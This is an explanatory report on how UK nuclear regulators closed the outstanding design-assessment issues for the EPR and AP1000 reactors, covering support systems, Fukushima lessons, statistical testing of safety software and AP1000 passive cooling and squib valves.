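The doors show why ONR wanted the consequences of failure analysed. While the companies assumed that the doors would never fail, they had little reason to ask whether the plant needed them. Once they had to calculate the effects of a failure, they found that the plant didn't need the doors.

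ONR had raised its concern about the pool before the Fukushima accident, and the chief inspector's report on the accident later recommended that new reactors have as few openings in their fuel pools as possible. ONR judged that the changes took account of this recommendation. It closed the issue and left some details of the analysis to the future licensee.

### The essential support systems

Safety systems depend on support systems that supply power, ventilation, compressed air and cooling water. An emergency pump, for example, needs electricity, and the electronics that control it may fail if the room gets too hot. At the end of Step 4, EDF and AREVA had no design-basis safety case for losing these support systems. This was a serious gap, because the failure of one could disable several safety systems that the rest of the safety case treated as separate.

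ONR let the companies either show that the existing design was adequate or use the new analysis as a basis for changing it. The companies considered the partial and complete failure of each support system, and made many changes.

They raised the safety class of much of the ventilation and chilled-water equipment in the safeguard buildings, which house the parallel safety trains. They gave the main control room a new air-conditioning system made up of several local units. They also moved pumps and valves to different electrical supplies, and gave the emergency boration system, which helps stop the nuclear reaction, a backup supply. To make room for some of the new equipment, they added a storey to two of the safeguard buildings.

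The extra storey is a strong argument for the bar on nuclear island construction. If those buildings had already been standing when the companies finished the analysis, the choice would have been between an expensive alteration and a weaker solution. The issue was resolvable, as described in the interim acceptance, but resolving it changed the shape of the plant.

ONR's inspectors checked whether the reactor would still have enough working equipment to shut down safely if it lost any one support system. They also checked that the equipment was varied enough to be unlikely to fail together from a single cause. They were satisfied on both points, but noted that the modifications still needed significant development, which they thought the companies could best do at the site stage. ONR therefore closed the issue after agreeing the changes in outline, before anyone had designed them in detail.

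### The lessons of Fukushima

EDF and AREVA answered the Fukushima issue with 16 improvements, grouped into five design changes. These included better flood protection for the emergency power supplies, longer-lasting batteries, connection points for mobile generators, and mobile pumps to add water to the fuel pool. A telephone network powered by the speaker's voice would let staff communicate after a loss of electricity.

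The improvements came from a review of how the plant would cope with events worse than those it was designed for. The companies calculated that, except for some parts of the fuel, the plant could withstand earthquake ground acceleration of 0.61 g, more than twice the 0.25 g in the design basis (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Flood risk depends mainly on the height of the site, so most of the work on flooding had to wait.

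The results for loss of power were mixed. The EPR has emergency diesel generators and a second set, called the ultimate diesel generators, in case those fail. EDF and AREVA estimated that if the plant lost its supply of cooling water, the electricity grid and the first set of diesels while running at power, a severe accident would not begin for six and a half days, provided the second set worked and operators took the right actions. If both sets of diesels failed, the core would start to heat up and melt after about two hours, and the containment would fail after two days.

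This is a "cliff edge", where one more failure makes the outcome suddenly much worse. The Fukushima volume of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) acknowledges that the proposed modifications did not improve the cliff edge. Most would let existing safety systems run longer or help staff manage an accident once it had begun. The companies proposed, as one of the modifications, to pump fuel from the first set of diesels to the second, but ONR pointed out that the first set would already have failed for some reason, and that the transfer might introduce a common cause of failure.

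ONR closed the issue anyway. The companies did not have to remove every weakness to resolve it, and ONR was satisfied that they had adopted reasonably practicable measures. It left further options to the licensee, including pumps driven by steam instead of electricity, which EDF and AREVA had rejected before the accident.

ONR's public summary in December 2012 was more reassuring on this issue. In it, ONR concluded that the companies had provided appropriate evidence that the plant could remain in a safe state after losing power or cooling. The two-hour estimate appeared in the full report, in March 2013.

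### Why the documents came last

The last issue concerned the documents that defined the accepted design: the safety report, the list of everything submitted and the description of the reference design. Closing any of the others could change all three documents, so the regulators could not finish checking them until they had dealt with the other issues.

This issue also had a difficult history. In late 2010 EDF and AREVA had proposed adding 282 changes from the Flamanville project to the British design, which they had frozen as it stood in 2008. In November 2011, before the regulators had agreed to those changes, EDF said it wanted to add about 100 more. When the regulators inspected the work that month, they found that EDF and AREVA had given their shared contractor different versions of the reference design. Neither version fully matched the one agreed for GDA, according to the volume on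 documents in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013).

In February 2012 the regulators told the companies they could either bring all the GDA documents up to the same level of detail as the Flamanville changes or leave most of those changes out. The companies chose to leave them out. They also stopped updating the system design manuals, which describe individual systems in detail, because it was impractical to include all the agreed changes in time. The regulators accepted an amended resolution plan in which the companies would instead write instructions for a future licensee to update the manuals.

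This was a substantial concession, because the regulators had said when they raised the issue that they expected to see amended manuals. Without the manuals, the regulators could not assess how well EDF and AREVA controlled their contractor's updates, so they passed that question to the licensee.

The regulators were stricter about the safety report. They found technical inconsistencies between its chapters and an error in a supporting calculation, and the companies added a consistency check across the whole report. A further inspection in September 2012 found that the checks were working. The companies submitted the final report on 30 November, with a list of documents that omitted two items. They corrected the list on 6 December, and the regulators closed the issue the next day.

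The regulators had been reviewing chapters and drafts throughout the year, so the last few days were less hurried than these dates suggest. They still had very little time to examine the complete final set.

### The 82 design changes

ONR often summed up the results of its work on the EPR by citing 82 design changes. By its own breakdown, only 54 of them came from the close-out phase. EDF and AREVA had already identified 12, and the regulators agreed another 16 during Step 4. In the conclusions of its 2012 summary, however, ONR wrote as if all 82 had come from resolving the issues.

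The table below groups those 54 changes by subject, using the list in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's report on the documents. Two changes fall under more than one subject, and the table lists them under safety classification.

| Subject | Design changes during close-out |
|---|---|
| Control and instrumentation | 10 |
| Safety classification of equipment | 9 |
| Essential support systems | 8 |
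| Consistency of the documents | 7 |
| Internal hazards | 5 |
| Spent fuel pool | 5 |
| Lessons of Fukushima | 5 |
| Boron dilution | 3 |
| Structural integrity | 2 |
| **Total** | **54** |

Some of these changes mattered much more than others. Most of the seven changes for consistency finished adding Flamanville modifications that the companies had put into only some of the British documents. One replaced welds with bolts in a storage rack for new fuel, which made the rack easier to build. By contrast, a single entry under support systems could involve new equipment in several buildings.

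The list also shows that 15 of the 31 issues led to at least one of the 54 changes to the reactor. ONR closed the other 16 using new documents and analysis, although for one of them, on leaks from steam generator tubes, it had already agreed a design change during Step 4. So about half of the issues turned out to be gaps in the argument that could be filled without further changes to the design, and in December 2011 nobody could have said with confidence which issues those were.

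### Did the calendar affect the judgements?

The dates suggest that both sides were aiming for the end of 2012. NNB GenCo, the Hinkley Point C company, worked closely with EDF and AREVA during close-out and wanted early results to fit its own schedule for design and contracts. In December the regulators announced 12 closures at once, bringing the total to 30 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*). Including the final issue, they announced 13 of the 31 closures that month. This batch is weak evidence of haste, since the assessments behind it had taken months.

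The regulators' handling of late design changes is stronger evidence. They set a cut-off of 31 May 2012 for their usual procedure, which required a full analysis of how each change affected the rest of the design. Forty of the 54 changes arrived after that date, including all those related to the fuel pool, the support systems and Fukushima. For these, the regulators accepted a high-level assessment of the wider effects instead, along with a fuller safety justification at the outset. A future licensee would have to complete the analysis and show that the risks of each change were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

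In five cases the regulators commented on a draft change and the companies submitted it without dealing with the comments. The regulators decided the comments were not important enough to justify rejecting the changes, and put the comments on a list for the licensee.

The regulators had a reasonable argument for this approach, since the late changes improved the safety of the design they accepted. But they could have postponed full acceptance until the companies had finished the analysis. Their decision not to wait suggests that the schedule had some influence on how much work they required before closing the issues.

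It is harder to show that ONR accepted an inadequate answer because of the schedule. Its inspectors rejected the assumption about leaking pipes, commissioned their own calculations and refused to accept hundreds of poorly explained changes from Flamanville. A regulator interested only in finishing on time would have avoided at least some of this work.

The extra panel offered some protection because an inspector who had spent months negotiating with a company could not close an issue alone. However, the panel was part of ONR, and its members would have felt the same pressure to finish. ONR reported that all 31 issues passed through it, but did not state in its description of the panel whether it ever sent one back, so we cannot tell how demanding it was.

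Publication was a different kind of check. Much of the evidence for the worry about timing comes from ONR's own reports, which openly describe the shortened procedure, the abandoned manuals and the two-hour cliff edge. ONR would probably not have published them if it were trying to hide a rushed decision. But most outsiders read the reasoning too late to affect the outcome. When the approval came out, Nuclear Engineering International noted that the detailed reports were not yet available. ONR's *Reports detail assessment of new reactor design issues* (2013) shows that they had all been published only by 28 March 2013, 15 weeks after full acceptance.

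Vincent de Rivaz, the chief executive of EDF Energy, welcomed the approval, saying the project would start with a stable design. The design was more settled than a year earlier, but the regulators had deferred part of the remaining work. Judging by Bateman's count, closing the 31 issues added about 240 Assessment Findings to those from Step 4. ONR said the design had reduced risks to ALARP, but qualified this with "for this stage in the design process", and the licensee still had to demonstrate it for 40 of the design changes.

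## How can a software issue be closed before the software is finished?

Six of the EPR's 31 GDA Issues concerned control and instrumentation (the plant's electronics and software). ONR closed all six in 2012, before anyone had finished the software for a British EPR or run the most important tests on it. For several of these issues, ONR accepted a method, a trial of the method and a programme of future work.

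### The objection to the original design

EDF and AREVA based the design on two computer platforms, which are families of hardware and basic software on which engineers build particular systems. AREVA's Teleperm XS, developed for nuclear plants, ran the protection system, which shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency equipment. SPPA-T2000, a Siemens product for general commercial use, ran most of the ordinary controls. It also ran a safety system that backed up the protection system in certain faults.

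British inspectors reviewed this arrangement in Step 3, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation published their findings in its 2013 technical report on control and instrumentation. The same company had originally developed both platforms, so they were more likely to share a weakness. The systems were also highly interconnected. In Britain a safety system normally only sends information out, but in the EPR less important systems could send signals into the protection system. The control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class.

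The inspectors also objected to the reliability figures. Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. EDF and AREVA claimed 1 in 100,000 for the shared parts of Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 for those of SPPA-T2000. Nuclear standards and guidance put the normal limit for a computer-based system at 1 in 10,000. Adding identical copies of a system does not protect against a software error, because the error is a mistake in the design and every copy contains it.

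The companies could not simply claim lower reliability, because their study showed that more believable figures would put the plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels, the upper limits the regulator expects a new plant to meet.

The regulators made the matter a Regulatory Issue in a letter of 16 April 2009, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*. They raised only two Regulatory Issues for the EPR, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK European Pressurised Reactor (UK EPR)*. The other concerned information the Environment Agency needed for its assessment, so this was the only one about the design.

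Regulators in other countries were examining the same family of systems. ONR cited international standards and guidance from the French regulator's advisory group to support the reliability limit. The French regulator had its own concern about the quality records of the tests from SPPA-T2000's original development. ONR left the future licensee to show that this concern did not undermine the British safety case. Teleperm XS was less contentious. The American regulator had completed a safety assessment of it, and ONR's favourable view agreed with a common position reached in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, in which national regulators compare their reviews of new reactors.

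The regulators did not all have the same objections, partly because the designs differed. In the Finnish and American EPRs, for example, the controls on the backup panel are always live, but in the British design operators have to switch them on. I-Nuclear's *EDF, Areva overhaul UK EPR design review efforts to meet end-year deadline* (2012) quoted an ONR spokeswoman as saying the systems appeared similar only "superficially". The question was still open in Britain then, in September 2012, and several of the companies' documents were due later that year.

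### What a third system changes

EDF and AREVA responded by adding the Non-Computerised Safety System. It performs its safety functions with relatively simple electronics and no software, although it uses some computerised parts for alarms and data logging. It has four sets of equipment and acts automatically when at least two of them detect the need. Operators can also use it manually.

The new system let the companies claim lower reliability for the other two systems. The table uses the failure probabilities in the technical report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The products in the last row were calculated from those figures and are not ONR's own.

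| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system on Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety functions on SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| All fail together, if independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

EDF and AREVA had replaced two claims that they could not support with three more modest ones, each within the normal limits for its type of system. The three new claims multiply to the same figure as the original two.

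The safety case gave a one-in-a-million probability of losing both computer platforms, which is the product of their revised claims. Multiplying the claims is valid only if the platforms fail independently. If they share an error that disables both once in 100,000 demands, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in a million, mostly because of the shared error. Making either platform more reliable in other ways would then hardly help.

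This concern had some basis. When the companies compared the two platforms during close-out, they found hardware and software components common to both. They promised to replace a piece of firmware in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000, and to stop using another chip.

They also proposed that the non-computerised system share sensors and signal-processing modules with the safety system on SPPA-T2000. If the two systems were independent, both would fail once in 100,000 demands. But if the shared equipment failed once in 10,000 demands, both would fail at least that often. Their preliminary estimate was that the plant's overall risk was still acceptable, but they agreed to consider a third, separate set of sensors if detailed calculations showed otherwise. Because adding sensors might affect the plant's layout, ONR required the licensee to settle the question before pouring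 the safety-related concrete for the nuclear island.

A backup also has to detect the fault it is meant to handle. During close-out the companies added several shutdown signals to the safety system on SPPA-T2000, including ones for high neutron levels in the core and for a slowing coolant pump. These would protect the reactor if one of those faults coincided with a failure of the main protection system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's fault studies inspector said the control and instrumentation changes helped show that the plant had more than one way of dealing with frequent faults.

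After the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, it moved most of the unfinished work into a GDA Issue, *Issues Arising from RI02*, which had nine actions.

### The two legs of the software argument

In Britain, the safety case for the most important software has two "legs". One is production excellence, the evidence that the developers worked to a high standard. It includes compliance with nuclear software standards, records tracing each requirement to code and then to a test, and proper control of changes. The other is independent confidence building, in which people independent of the developers check the finished product.

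A good development process makes errors less likely but does not show how often the product will fail. Testing gives direct evidence about failures, but nobody can try every combination of inputs to a complex system.

At the end of Step 4, EDF and AREVA's safety case rested largely on production excellence. The companies had at first been unfamiliar with the second leg, independent checking, and they doubted that its methods were mature. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore raised a GDA Issue requiring a programme of independent checks on the protection system "to be fully defined and agreed". ONR explained in its December 2012 public summary that the work concentrated on pilot studies to find out whether the methods were viable for this software.

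One pilot used static analysis, which examines software without running it. Analysts turn the original requirements into a mathematical specification and check the code against it. This can reveal errors in conditions that no tester thought to try. EDF and AREVA chose some of the most complex parts of the specification for the pilot, and afterwards agreed to analyse nearly all the protection system's software this way. The full method did not work for one module, which sets up the software for a particular application, so they proposed to work backwards from its code to find out what it did.

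Another pilot concerned the compiler, which turns engineers' code into the binary instructions that the machine runs and can introduce errors in the process. The companies proposed to translate the binary back into the original language, using different algorithms from the compiler's, and to investigate any differences from the original code. Engineers had used a similar process for the protection system at Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. EDF and AREVA confirmed that the proposed method was feasible for the central units of the EPR's protection system.

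The companies had not settled on a method for finding every kind of error. Some errors arise when a computer runs several tasks at once and the tasks interfere with one another. The companies planned to look for these with a modelling technique if research under way in the British nuclear industry showed that it would work, and to rely on other methods, such as manual review, if it did not.

### Why about 50,000 tests?

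ONR wanted statistical testing to provide a failure probability, which static analysis and compiler checks don't give. In statistical testing, testers simulate a large number of demands on the system and check whether it responds correctly each time. ONR regarded this as the only way to validate a numerical reliability claim for a complex system. It expected 50,000 tests on representative hardware. EDF and AREVA at first committed to 5,000, and proposed to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as research.

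ONR attributed its figure to "standard statistical theory". The calculation below is a reconstruction, not ONR's own, but it gives a similar number.

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and that one demand does not affect the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want enough tests that a system this unreliable would probably fail at least one of them. If they want confidence C, they set the chance of passing every test equal to 1 − C:

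(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and C = 99%, n is about 46,050. A system whose true failure probability is 1 in 10,000 or higher has at most a 1% chance of passing that many tests without a failure. The next table gives the number of tests for each failure probability in the EPR's case.

| Failure probability | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Where the companies claimed it |
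|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | SPPA-T2000, revised |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | Non-computerised backup |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | Protection system, revised |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | Protection system, original |

The programme the companies agreed with ONR closely matches these numbers. The protection system has four divisions, and the companies planned 46,500 statistical tests on equipment set up to represent one of them. They added 500 on each of the other three, and another 500 on each of the four for functions that not every division has, bringing the total to 50,000. For SPPA-T2000 they planned 500 tests on statistical principles, slightly more than the 459 in the table. The match suggests the planners were aiming for 99% confidence.

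The original offer of 5,000 tests would have given 99% confidence that the failure probability was no worse than about 1 in 1,000, but only 39% confidence that it was no worse than the 1 in 10,000 the companies were claiming. When the companies lowered the reliability they claimed for the protection system, they needed only about a tenth as many tests to support the claim.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

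- The tests must resemble the demands that a real plant would make, in roughly the right proportions. Fifty thousand easy cases would say little about a rare, difficult one.
- Each test must be independent of the others. If the computer retains something from one test that affects the next, the testers have less evidence than the count suggests.
- The testers need a reliable way to recognise a wrong response.
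- The hardware and software under test must match what the operator will install.

The last assumption is the main reason nobody could do the tests during GDA. The software for a British protection system depended on design details that the companies had not settled, including some of the values at which the system would shut down the reactor. Tests of the Flamanville version would have been evidence only about Flamanville. Similarly, if a test exposed an error and the developers corrected it, the earlier successes would no longer count in full, because they came from different software.

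### What ONR had when it closed the issues

ONR closed the issue about the protection system once the programme was defined. It left the work itself as an Assessment Finding for the licensee to complete before raising the reactor's power. The table shows how far the other issues followed the same pattern.

| Issue | What ONR accepted | What was still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Non-computerised backup | Choice of technology, functional requirements and an outline safety case | Development of the modules and their reliability data |
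| Checks on the protection system | Pilot studies and an agreed programme | The results |
| Trail from claims to evidence | A revised map of the safety case | Much of the evidence |
| Devices with embedded software | A method and two incomplete trials | Completion of the trials, then approval of every device |
| Obsolete platform | A comparison of the old and new versions | Evidence from systems built on the new version |
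| Architecture | Agreed changes, criteria and first analyses | Analyses of the final design |

To link their claims to evidence, EDF and AREVA started with six high-level claims, which they divided into 40 key claims and then into 130 smaller ones. The inspectors could not tell where the main claims came from, and some of the "arguments" were only further claims. The companies dropped the 130 smaller claims, identified the source of each key claim and explained how the evidence would support it.

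One of the 40 key claims was that all systems important to safety "are designed, manufactured and installed" to suitable standards. In 2012 nobody had yet manufactured or installed the British systems, so this claim could only be a commitment. The inspectors noted that a significant amount of the evidence was still missing, and closed the issue partly on the companies' promise to add it. But in its public summary, the Office for Nuclear Regulation said the documents "demonstrate that the high level and key claims have been met". Readers who saw only the summary could easily have thought the evidence was complete.

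Ordinary industrial components such as sensors and valves increasingly contain small computers. ONR calls these components "smart devices". Reactor companies buy them from suppliers who may not want to reveal their code. EDF and AREVA wanted to leave the subject to the site stage. ONR insisted on using GDA to assess the method for justifying the devices, because in its experience justifying them took a long time and could cause expensive delays late in a project.

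The GDA Issue required the companies to try their method on one device from each of the two highest safety classes. They chose a temperature transmitter for the highest class and a chart recorder for the next. Early in close-out they found they could not finish the transmitter trial in time, and offered a progress report instead. By then they had reviewed only samples of the transmitter's software. Its settings could also be changed over an infrared link that used third-party software. The companies claimed that this software could not interfere with the safety functions, but did not justify the claim. On the chart recorder they had not finished the hardware assessment or the statistical testing. ONR closed the issue and passed these gaps to the licensee.

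The obsolete platform was a simpler problem. ONR had assessed a version of SPPA-T2000 that it believed would no longer be available for a British plant. EDF and AREVA listed how the new version differed and gave evidence that the changes did not make it less safe. They still had to show that the particular systems they would build on it were adequate.

ONR closed one action despite an unfavourable early result on response times. In initial tests, one response took 1.7 seconds, although the companies' own requirement was 1.5. The companies said the 1.5-second figure was an operating target, not a safety requirement, and planned more tests, including some on the new platform. The inspector was still concerned that slow displays could cause operators to lose confidence in them, but closed the action because there had been "sufficient progress". In the public summary, ONR said the design analysis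 showed that the response times were adequate.

### Was this really closure?

One argument for calling the issue closed is that the licensee could still correct the software after pouring the concrete, unlike the layout of a building. ONR also had practical reasons to agree the methods early. A company that knows it will need a supplier's source code can ask for it before buying the device, and if it knows it must run 50,000 tests, it can allow time for them before the plant is due to start.

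The pilots also made the agreed programme more credible than a promise alone, because they tested whether the methods worked on this software and showed where one of them did not. Meanwhile the companies had added a backup to the design, removed some of the incoming links and agreed to replace components that the two platforms shared. These improvements did not depend on the outcome of the later tests.

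But a sound method can still give a bad result. The protection system might fail a test, and ONR's agreement to the programme was no evidence that it would pass. By the time the licensee had the results, it would have built most of the plant and would be under great pressure to find a solution that did not delay operation. ONR would still have its powers under the site licence, but it could no longer use the bar on nuclear island construction as leverage.

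Some of the missing evidence could have been produced in 2012. Teleperm XS was about 20 years old, but in Step 4 the inspectors could not find a document that set out the requirements for the platform. They left the licensee to find or write one, although AREVA could have done so during GDA because the work did not depend on unfinished British software.

"Closed" therefore fairly describes the issue about checks on the protection system, because ONR had asked for an agreed programme and got one, and the results could not have existed yet. The word fits the smart devices issue less well, because ONR had asked for two trials and the companies had completed neither. In both cases, ONR had settled how to find out later whether the software was good enough.

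ONR's technical report makes this reasonably clear, because it lists what the licensee still had to do after each closure. In this subject alone, close-out added about 20 Assessment Findings to the 32 from Step 4. ONR was more confident in its public summary, where it wrote that the independent checks and production excellence together "will ensure" a very low likelihood of an error remaining in the protection system. Nobody had yet run the 50,000 tests, which were intended partly to check that claim.

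## How were the AP1000's 51 issues closed after a long pause?

Westinghouse stopped work on the British assessment after receiving interim acceptance in December 2011, and resumed it in 2014. ONR formally closed all 51 GDA Issues between 14 October 2016 and 21 March 2017, and gave the design full acceptance that same month. In the meantime, Westinghouse had changed the reactor for its American and Chinese customers, and ONR had revised the principles it used to judge the design. Westinghouse had also lost track of some of the criticisms it was supposed to answer.

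### Why Westinghouse stopped and came back

EDF intended to build EPRs in Britain itself, but in 2011 no utility had committed to building an AP1000 there. Closing the issues would be expensive because Westinghouse, as the requesting party, had to pay the regulators as well as its own engineers, so it waited for a customer.

It found one in NuGen, which planned a nuclear power station at Moorside, West Cumbria. In January 2014 Toshiba, the majority owner of Westinghouse, agreed to buy 60% of NuGen. NuGen announced that it would build three AP1000s and expected them to operate from 2024, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017).

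ONR's documents date the restart to either 2014 or 2015 because it happened in stages. Westinghouse re-entered GDA in the summer of 2014 and assembled its team in September. The "closure phase", in which ONR assessed the answers, began in 2015. Westinghouse froze a new version of the design that January and then drew up new schedules, including one dated 6 March for an issue about passive cooling (Westinghouse, 2015). The pause therefore lasted about two and a half years until Westinghouse returned, or just over three until the closure phase began.

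### What had gone out of date

The interim acceptance was valid for ten years, so it did not lapse. But it applied to the design as it stood on 16 September 2010, and Westinghouse had since approved many changes to the standard AP1000. The company graded each change from 1 to 4 by its potential effect on safety, and needed ONR's agreement to bring any change in the top two grades into GDA.

The new design reference point, 31 January 2015, included 63 changes in those two grades. Westinghouse later added nine more, and ONR's inspectors reviewed and agreed to all 72. ONR did not think the changes had a significant impact on the generic design. That judgment matters because the inspectors were not repeating the whole assessment and relied largely on their 2011 conclusions for everything outside the 51 issues.

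The standards had also changed. In the closure phase, ONR used the 2014 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles instead of the 2006 one. Westinghouse had designed the main pressure vessels to the 1998 edition of an American engineering code, with amendments from 2000. ONR had already left the future licensee to find out what a current edition would change. In its 2017 summary, ONR acknowledged that taking account of newer standards can be difficult after a significant pause.

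Westinghouse also had to replace its resolution plans, and ONR published the new ones.

The delay had one benefit. While the British assessment was paused, Westinghouse was building AP1000s in China and the United States, and had to finish designing and testing parts that had been little more than concepts in 2011.

### The safety report that arrived too late

The December 2009 safety report behind the interim acceptance was Westinghouse's third version. ONR found that the first, sent in December 2008, was not a coherent safety case and relied too heavily on a document that Westinghouse had adapted from its American licensing papers. A revision in April 2009 made only editorial changes. That summer ONR reminded the company that the American papers did not address British requirements such as ALARP, but the December 2009 version still relied on them too heavily.

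Westinghouse then began a thorough rewrite. It submitted a draft in December 2010, when the inspectors were finishing their own reports and could offer only brief comments. The final version came on 30 March 2011, too late for Step 4. ONR therefore raised issue CC-02, which required a consolidated report that matched the up-to-date design.

In July 2015 Westinghouse submitted a separate strategy for updating each of the report's 28 chapters. It submitted the chapters over the following year and revised them in response to ONR's comments and the answers to the other issues. Some technical chapters went through several drafts and reached final form only in early 2017.

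The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted the report as good enough to close this issue and end GDA. It found the content significantly improved, but said Westinghouse had addressed its comments on the 2010 draft only "to a certain extent". A future licensee would still have "a great deal of work" to do before the report could support a first consent for construction. That is consistent with the purpose of GDA, though a reader might expect a higher standard from the word "consolidated".

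In its *Supplement to the decision document AP1000*, the Environment Agency concluded that Westinghouse had resolved both this issue and the one on Fukushima.

### The closure procedure

As with the EPR, the inspector for each topic had to persuade a panel of GDA managers, chaired by the head of GDA, before ONR would close an issue. The panel made much the same checks as for the EPR, and also confirmed that the inspector had drafted any Assessment Findings.

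The panel agreed to closure only in principle, and an issue stayed formally open until ONR had approved the inspector's final report. With the EPR, closure had come before the report. The change explains why no issue closed until more than two years after Westinghouse returned, and why all 51 then closed in about five months. ONR published the 42 reports on the issues and its summary at the end of March 2017. This time outsiders could read the reasoning when the outcome was announced, but they still could not influence the decision.

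| | EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA Issues | 31 | 51 |
| Documents submitted in close-out | about 450 | about 600 |
| Formal questions from ONR | 165 | about 500 |
| First formal closure | 28 March 2012 | 14 October 2016 |
| Last formal closure | 7 December 2012 | 21 March 2017 |
| New Assessment Findings | about 240 | 112 |

ONR and Westinghouse also held about 1,020 meetings, or about 20 per issue. ONR's inspectors spent almost 6,000 days on the work, for which Westinghouse paid about £11.5 million. ONR placed 14 contracts with outside specialists, worth about £2.5 million. It asked roughly ten questions per AP1000 issue, against five per EPR issue. This suggests that Westinghouse's answers needed more correction or explanation, though the issues differed too much in size for the ratio to prove it.

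Three of the 51 issues show how differently closure could work out.

### Water that had to find its way back

The AP1000's passive cooling reuses its own water. If the reactor shuts down and loses its normal cooling, but its main circuit does not leak, hot water from the reactor circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment vessel. The tank water heats up and eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, which water and air cool from the outside. The water then runs down the wall to a gutter that leads back to the tank.

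Some of the water never returns to the tank because it drips off the dome, collects on equipment or drains into the basement. The falling water level in the tank exposes the heat exchanger, which gradually stops cooling the reactor.

Westinghouse had claimed that the system could remove heat indefinitely. Its *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-FS-06* cites a claimed return rate of 95%, for which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wanted evidence. ONR's *GDA Issue GI-AP1000-FS-06* (2017) records that the fault calculations had assumed 90%, at which the tank loses water twice as fast. The longest of the relevant calculations covered only about nine hours of a fault, although the safety case claimed that the plant would meet its safety limits for 72 hours. ONR required Westinghouse to prove that the cooling would last for 72 hours or change the design.

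The problem affected every AP1000 in the world. ONR told the American and Chinese regulators about it, and Westinghouse worked on it for its projects in those countries while its British assessment was on hold. Regulators from five countries supported the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Common Position on AP1000 In-containment Refuelling Water Storage Tank (IRWST) Condensate Return* (2018), which traces the work back to the British issue.

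Westinghouse built a test rig to see how a film of water runs down the containment wall. A stiffening ring and the girder that carries the overhead crane stood in the water's path. The girder consists of 80 welded boxes with small holes at the corners. The designers had expected the water to pass through these holes, but not enough of it did in the tests.

Westinghouse therefore blocked the holes and added downspouts to carry water from the girder and the ring to the gutter. It reshaped the lip above the gutter and added gutters over the doorways. A later design review found that water would also condense inside the boxes, so the company sealed their undersides and added four more downspouts.

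Amec Foster Wheeler, a contractor reviewing the work for ONR, was not convinced by the first tests. Westinghouse had run them at unrealistic temperatures, and the contractor doubted Westinghouse's assumptions about how much water would fall from the welded seams of the dome. Westinghouse then provided results from a second rig that reproduced the conditions inside the containment more closely. It had built this rig to explore safety margins for other purposes and had not formally submitted the results to other regulators. The results supported the original assumptions, and ONR's inspector considered them important for closing the issue.

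Even with the new pipes, Westinghouse could not support everything it had claimed. It had defined a safe shutdown as cooling the reactor to below 215.6°C within 36 hours. With cautious assumptions, its calculations showed the plant staying stable and within its safety limits for 72 hours, but not reaching that temperature. The plant met the target only in calculations that used more realistic assumptions. Westinghouse changed its definition of a safe state and replaced "indefinitely" with "longer than 14 days".

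The inspector had reasons to accept the redefined target, although changing a target to fit the result would normally be a warning sign. The temperature came from an American industry objective for new plants and was not a point at which anything would fail. The realistic calculations showed no sudden deterioration at 14 days, and the heat exchanger would take about 28 days to become fully uncovered. On cautious assumptions, the cooling would start to fall behind after about seven days, but operators could then switch to another passive method that releases steam from the reactor and feeds in water.

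The inspector relied heavily on checks by others, particularly Amec Foster Wheeler and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had run its own calculations. This saved effort but made the British conclusion less independent.

ONR closed the issue without leaving any Assessment Findings. In 2011 it had correctly judged that the problem could be resolved, but the work went well beyond what it expected when it wrote the issue. The changes were cheap in Britain, where nobody had ordered any parts, but in China the builders had already installed the affected structures and had to adapt the solution to them.

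### Valves that work once

The AP1000 has 12 squib valves. Each opens when an electric current heats a wire and ignites a small explosive charge. Gas from the charge breaks a bolt holding up a piston, which drives down and shears the cap off the end of a pipe. Depending on the valve, this releases pressure from the reactor or lets cooling water in.

The valves were new to the British nuclear industry, which had no standards of its own for explosive components. Westinghouse used American military and aerospace standards. In 2011 ONR considered the designs largely conceptual and raised an issue with seven actions, covering the choice of valve, the design of its parts, the connected systems, and maintenance. By the time Westinghouse returned, it had made and tested valves for the American and Chinese plants.

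A squib valve can fail dangerously by not opening when the reactor needs it, or by opening when it should stay closed and letting coolant escape. Westinghouse claimed a probability of failure on demand of 5.8 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1,700, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Issue GI-AP1000-ME-01* (2017).

That figure is hard to test directly. Demonstrating it with 99% confidence would take about 7,900 firings without a failure, according to the formula that fits the EPR's software programme, and each firing uses up the charge and shears off the cap. Operators can't test an installed valve and then return it to service unchanged, as they could with a motor-driven one. The case for reliability therefore relies on component tests, including statistical trials to find the current that reliably fires the igniter and the highest current that reliably does not. It also depends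 on careful manufacture and inspection over the plant's 60-year life.

Some of the answers were simple engineering changes. The three valve designs use different shear caps, and fitting the wrong one could be dangerous. Westinghouse gave each design a different circle of bolt holes so a worker cannot attach the wrong cap.

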